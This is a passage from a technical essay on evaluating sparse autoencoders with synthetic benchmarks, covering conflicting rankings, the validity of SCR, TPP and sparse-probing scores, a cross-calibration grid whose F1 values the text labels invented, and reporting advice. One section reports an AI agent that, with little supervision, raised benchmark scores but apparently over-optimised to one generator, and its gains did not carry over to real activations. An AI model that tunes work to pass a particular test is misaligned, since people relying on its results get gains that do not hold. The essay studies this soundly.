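TopK still came first and Matryoshka last. Matryoshka therefore ranks first in one group's results and last in the other's on the same benchmark, so the generator alone cannot explain the conflict. Differences in width, L0, score or training method must also contribute.

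The choice of score can account for much of the difference in level. Suppose an SAE with 4,096 latents perfectly learned the most common quarter of the features and nothing else. Its MCC would be 1, because MCC averages over only 4,096 pairs. But each feature's largest similarity to any latent, averaged over all 16,384 features, would be about 0.35, because the remaining features would match a latent only by chance. So the same SAE could have an MCC near 0.76 and an average near 0.3.

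SAE width probably matters too. If features are nearly perpendicular, one latent can have a similarity of 0.5 with each of four features, so 4,096 latents could not raise the average similarity over all features much above 0.5. TopK exceeded that at both settings, so either these SAEs were wider than the benchmark recommends or the average was over latents instead of features.

The training methods also differ. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained their Matryoshka SAEs with a loss that revives dead latents separately in each nested part, which improved the results, especially at low L0. A direct test would be to train all the versions on one generator with the same training code, once with 4,096 latents and once with 16,384, and report both scores.

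### Scores judged by one generator

Some conclusions about real SAEs now depend on SynthSAEBench, including Chanin's verdicts on three SAEBench scores. The first, sparse probing, classifies inputs using only a few latents. The second, targeted probe perturbation (TPP), removes the latents that matter most to one classifier and checks that related classifiers still work. The third, spurious correlation removal (SCR), trains a classifier on two properties that always occur together, then tries to remove the unwanted one by switching off latents.

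He trained 35 SAEs on the benchmark, covering five versions at seven levels of L0, and built synthetic counterparts of the three tests. He then compared each score's ranking of the SAEs with the ranking by MCC. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings have the same order, and −1 means they have opposite orders.

| Score | Latents used or removed | Rank correlation with MCC |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 1 / 4 / 16 | 0.70 / 0.76 / 0.49 |
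| TPP | 10 / 100 / 500 | −0.03 / 0.46 / 0.60 |
| SCR | 10 / 100 / 500 | 0.65 / −0.15 / −0.64 |

Sparse probing with 16 latents did better on combinations of features, reaching 0.87. But it could not separate good SAEs on single features, where almost all of them were more than 99% accurate even though their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. At its usual setting of 10 removed latents, SCR gave an SAE built from the true features a lower score than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

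Chanin also repeated the test on three variants of the generator, training five new SAEs on each:

| Generator | SAEs | Sparse probing, 16 latents | SCR, 10 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 35 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Magnitudes 2.5 times as spread out | 5 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Frequencies halved | 5 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Frequencies multiplied by 1.5 | 5 | 1.00 | −0.10 |

He treats the swing from 0.90 to −0.10 as evidence against SCR, and says that noise in the choice of tasks can't explain it. But sparse probing, which he recommends, swings by just as much. He attributes its 0.00 to an MCC that did not rise steadily with L0 in that group of SAEs. The small number of SAEs is a simpler explanation for much of both swings. With five SAEs, the rank correlation between MCC and an unrelated score has a standard deviation of 0.5. This experiment can't show whether either verdict depends on the calibration,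 which would take dozens of SAEs per variant.

Chanin's reruns on real models support some of the verdicts, as do the four SAEs he followed through training on Gemma-2-2B, during which a good score should rise.

| Score | On synthetic data | On real models |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Mostly tracks MCC | Rises during training, and reruns vary by about 1% or less |
| TPP, 10 latents | Unrelated to MCC | Rises during training, but reruns vary by 39% |
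| TPP, 500 latents | Tracks MCC (0.60) but runs against F1 (−0.49) | Falls during training in all four SAEs |
| SCR, 10 latents | Tracks MCC, but underrates the true features | Falls during training in two of four SAEs |
| SCR, 500 latents | Runs against MCC | Falls during training in all four SAEs |

The case against SCR with many latents is the strongest, because results from synthetic data and real models agree. The case against TPP with 500 latents rests mainly on results from real models. The claim that sparse probing tracks the true features depends on synthetic data, because it cannot be confirmed on any real model.

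Another test on a real SAE complicates the recommendation. When Chanin shuffled the decoder columns, so that each latent wrote another latent's direction, the sparse probing score hardly changed, from 0.858 to 0.857, but TPP and SCR fell to almost zero. Sparse probing uses only the encoder, so it misses a serious fault that the two discredited scores detect. MCC would miss it too, since shuffling does not change the set of directions.

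### Tuning an SAE to one generator

A benchmark with one fixed generator also encourages researchers to tune their methods to it. In *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* (2026), Chanin describes having an AI agent work on SynthSAEBench-16k with little supervision. Within a couple of days, the agent had raised the best F1 from 0.88 to 0.97, matching the supervised classifiers, and the MCC from 0.78 to 0.84. A commenter's agents reached an F1 of 0.989 using a different approach.

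These gains show that an SAE can detect the planted features well even with a quarter as many latents as features, so the earlier limit came from the training methods. The implications for language models are less clear. One of the main changes added a correction step to refine the encoder's output. At the strength that worked best on the benchmark, this step seemed to break SAEs on real activations, and at lower strengths Chanin could not distinguish any benefit from noise. He suspects the agent over-optimised for this particular generator, and he planned to build a varied set of generators.

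The two scores also have different limits. Chanin trained a decoder with 4,096 columns on the true feature activity, which is equivalent to having a perfect encoder. Its MCC was only about 0.87, so an MCC of 0.84 is closer to the practical maximum than it looks, at least with the usual reconstruction objective.

### A cross-calibration grid

A varied set of generators should cover the range that independent evidence allows. The slope of the frequency curve, for example, might range from −0.5 to about −1.3. L0 and magnitude have to be varied together, because the length of real activations constrains only their combination. The number of features is unknown, so the researcher should also vary the number of latents per feature.

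When only an SAE can supply a setting, the researcher can calibrate one generator from each SAE version and test every version on every generator. The best-performing version may well change with the generator, because each encoder suits only certain kinds of concept, as Hindupur and colleagues showed, and each reference SAE is likely to leave out the concepts it handles badly. The tests should also include a generator calibrated without any SAE, because all the reference SAEs may share a bias, such as missing weak firings.

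The F1 scores in this grid are invented:

| Test SAE | Data from L1 | Data from JumpReLU | Data from TopK | Data without an SAE | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | **0.84** | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| JumpReLU | 0.78 | **0.86** | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| TopK | 0.69 | 0.73 | **0.83** | 0.72 | 0.69 |

Each version beats the other on data calibrated from its own kind (in bold). A researcher who tested only on the first column's data would report that L1 beats JumpReLU by 0.06. On the two generators derived from neither version, JumpReLU wins by 0.09 and 0.08.

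The average benefit of matching calibration is the mean of the bold cells minus the mean of the other cells in the first three columns:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i S_{ii} - \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \ne j} S_{ij} = 0.843 - 0.705 \approx 0.14$$

Here $S_{ij}$ is the score of version $i$ on data calibrated from version $j$, and $n$ is 3. Both averages weight every version and every generator equally, so a strong SAE or an easy dataset can't produce the difference. In this grid, the benefit of matching calibration is larger than most gaps between versions.

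JumpReLU is the most defensible choice because it has the best worst-case score and the best score on the data made without an SAE. But its lead over TopK on that data is only 0.02, which could be noise. Its lead of 0.09 on L1-calibrated data is less convincing because L1 and JumpReLU latents share the same kind of flat boundary. The worst case also depends on which generators are in the grid. A single absurd generator could determine it, so the ranges need independent support.

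Tuning can undo the benefit of the grid. For each synthetic configuration, *Beyond SAEs* trained its TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs with k set to 60, 90 and 120, and reported the best result. This shows what each method can do with suitable settings. A real model has no planted features to guide the choice of settings, so a second set of results should use a rule that also works there, such as the same L0 throughout. The researcher should also keep at least one generator out of the tuning.

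This takes a modest amount of compute. Five SAE versions, four generators and three seeds make 60 runs. At about 20 minutes per run on an H100 GPU, they take about 20 hours in total. By comparison, Chanin's longer training runs on Gemma-2-2B took about 12 hours per SAE.

### What to report

Average scores hide failures on rare features, so reports should also give results by feature frequency. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) does this with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and an SAE of equal width. It sorts the features into five frequency groups and plots the share of features in each group that have a matching latent with similarity above 0.8, along with the F1 of the matches. It also reports the measured L0 beside the main scores, which matters because the methods it compares had different targets.

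A report on calibrated synthetic data should include:

- **Sources of the settings:** where each number came from, and the version, width, L0, seed and training text of any reference SAE.
- **Test SAEs:** the number of latents per planted feature, the measured L0, the training method and the rule for tuning.
- **Scores:** direction and firing separately, with the matching rule, the features included in each average, and results by frequency.
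- **Uncertainty:** several seeds for every cell, with intervals. With three seeds, a 95% interval extends about 2.5 standard deviations either side of the mean.
- **The full grid:** every test SAE on every generator, with the cells where the reference and test SAEs are of the same kind clearly marked.
- **Robustness:** the worst case for each SAE version, every change of ranking, and the settings that nobody varied.
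- **Real activations:** the same SAE versions on a language model, beside baselines with frozen random parts.
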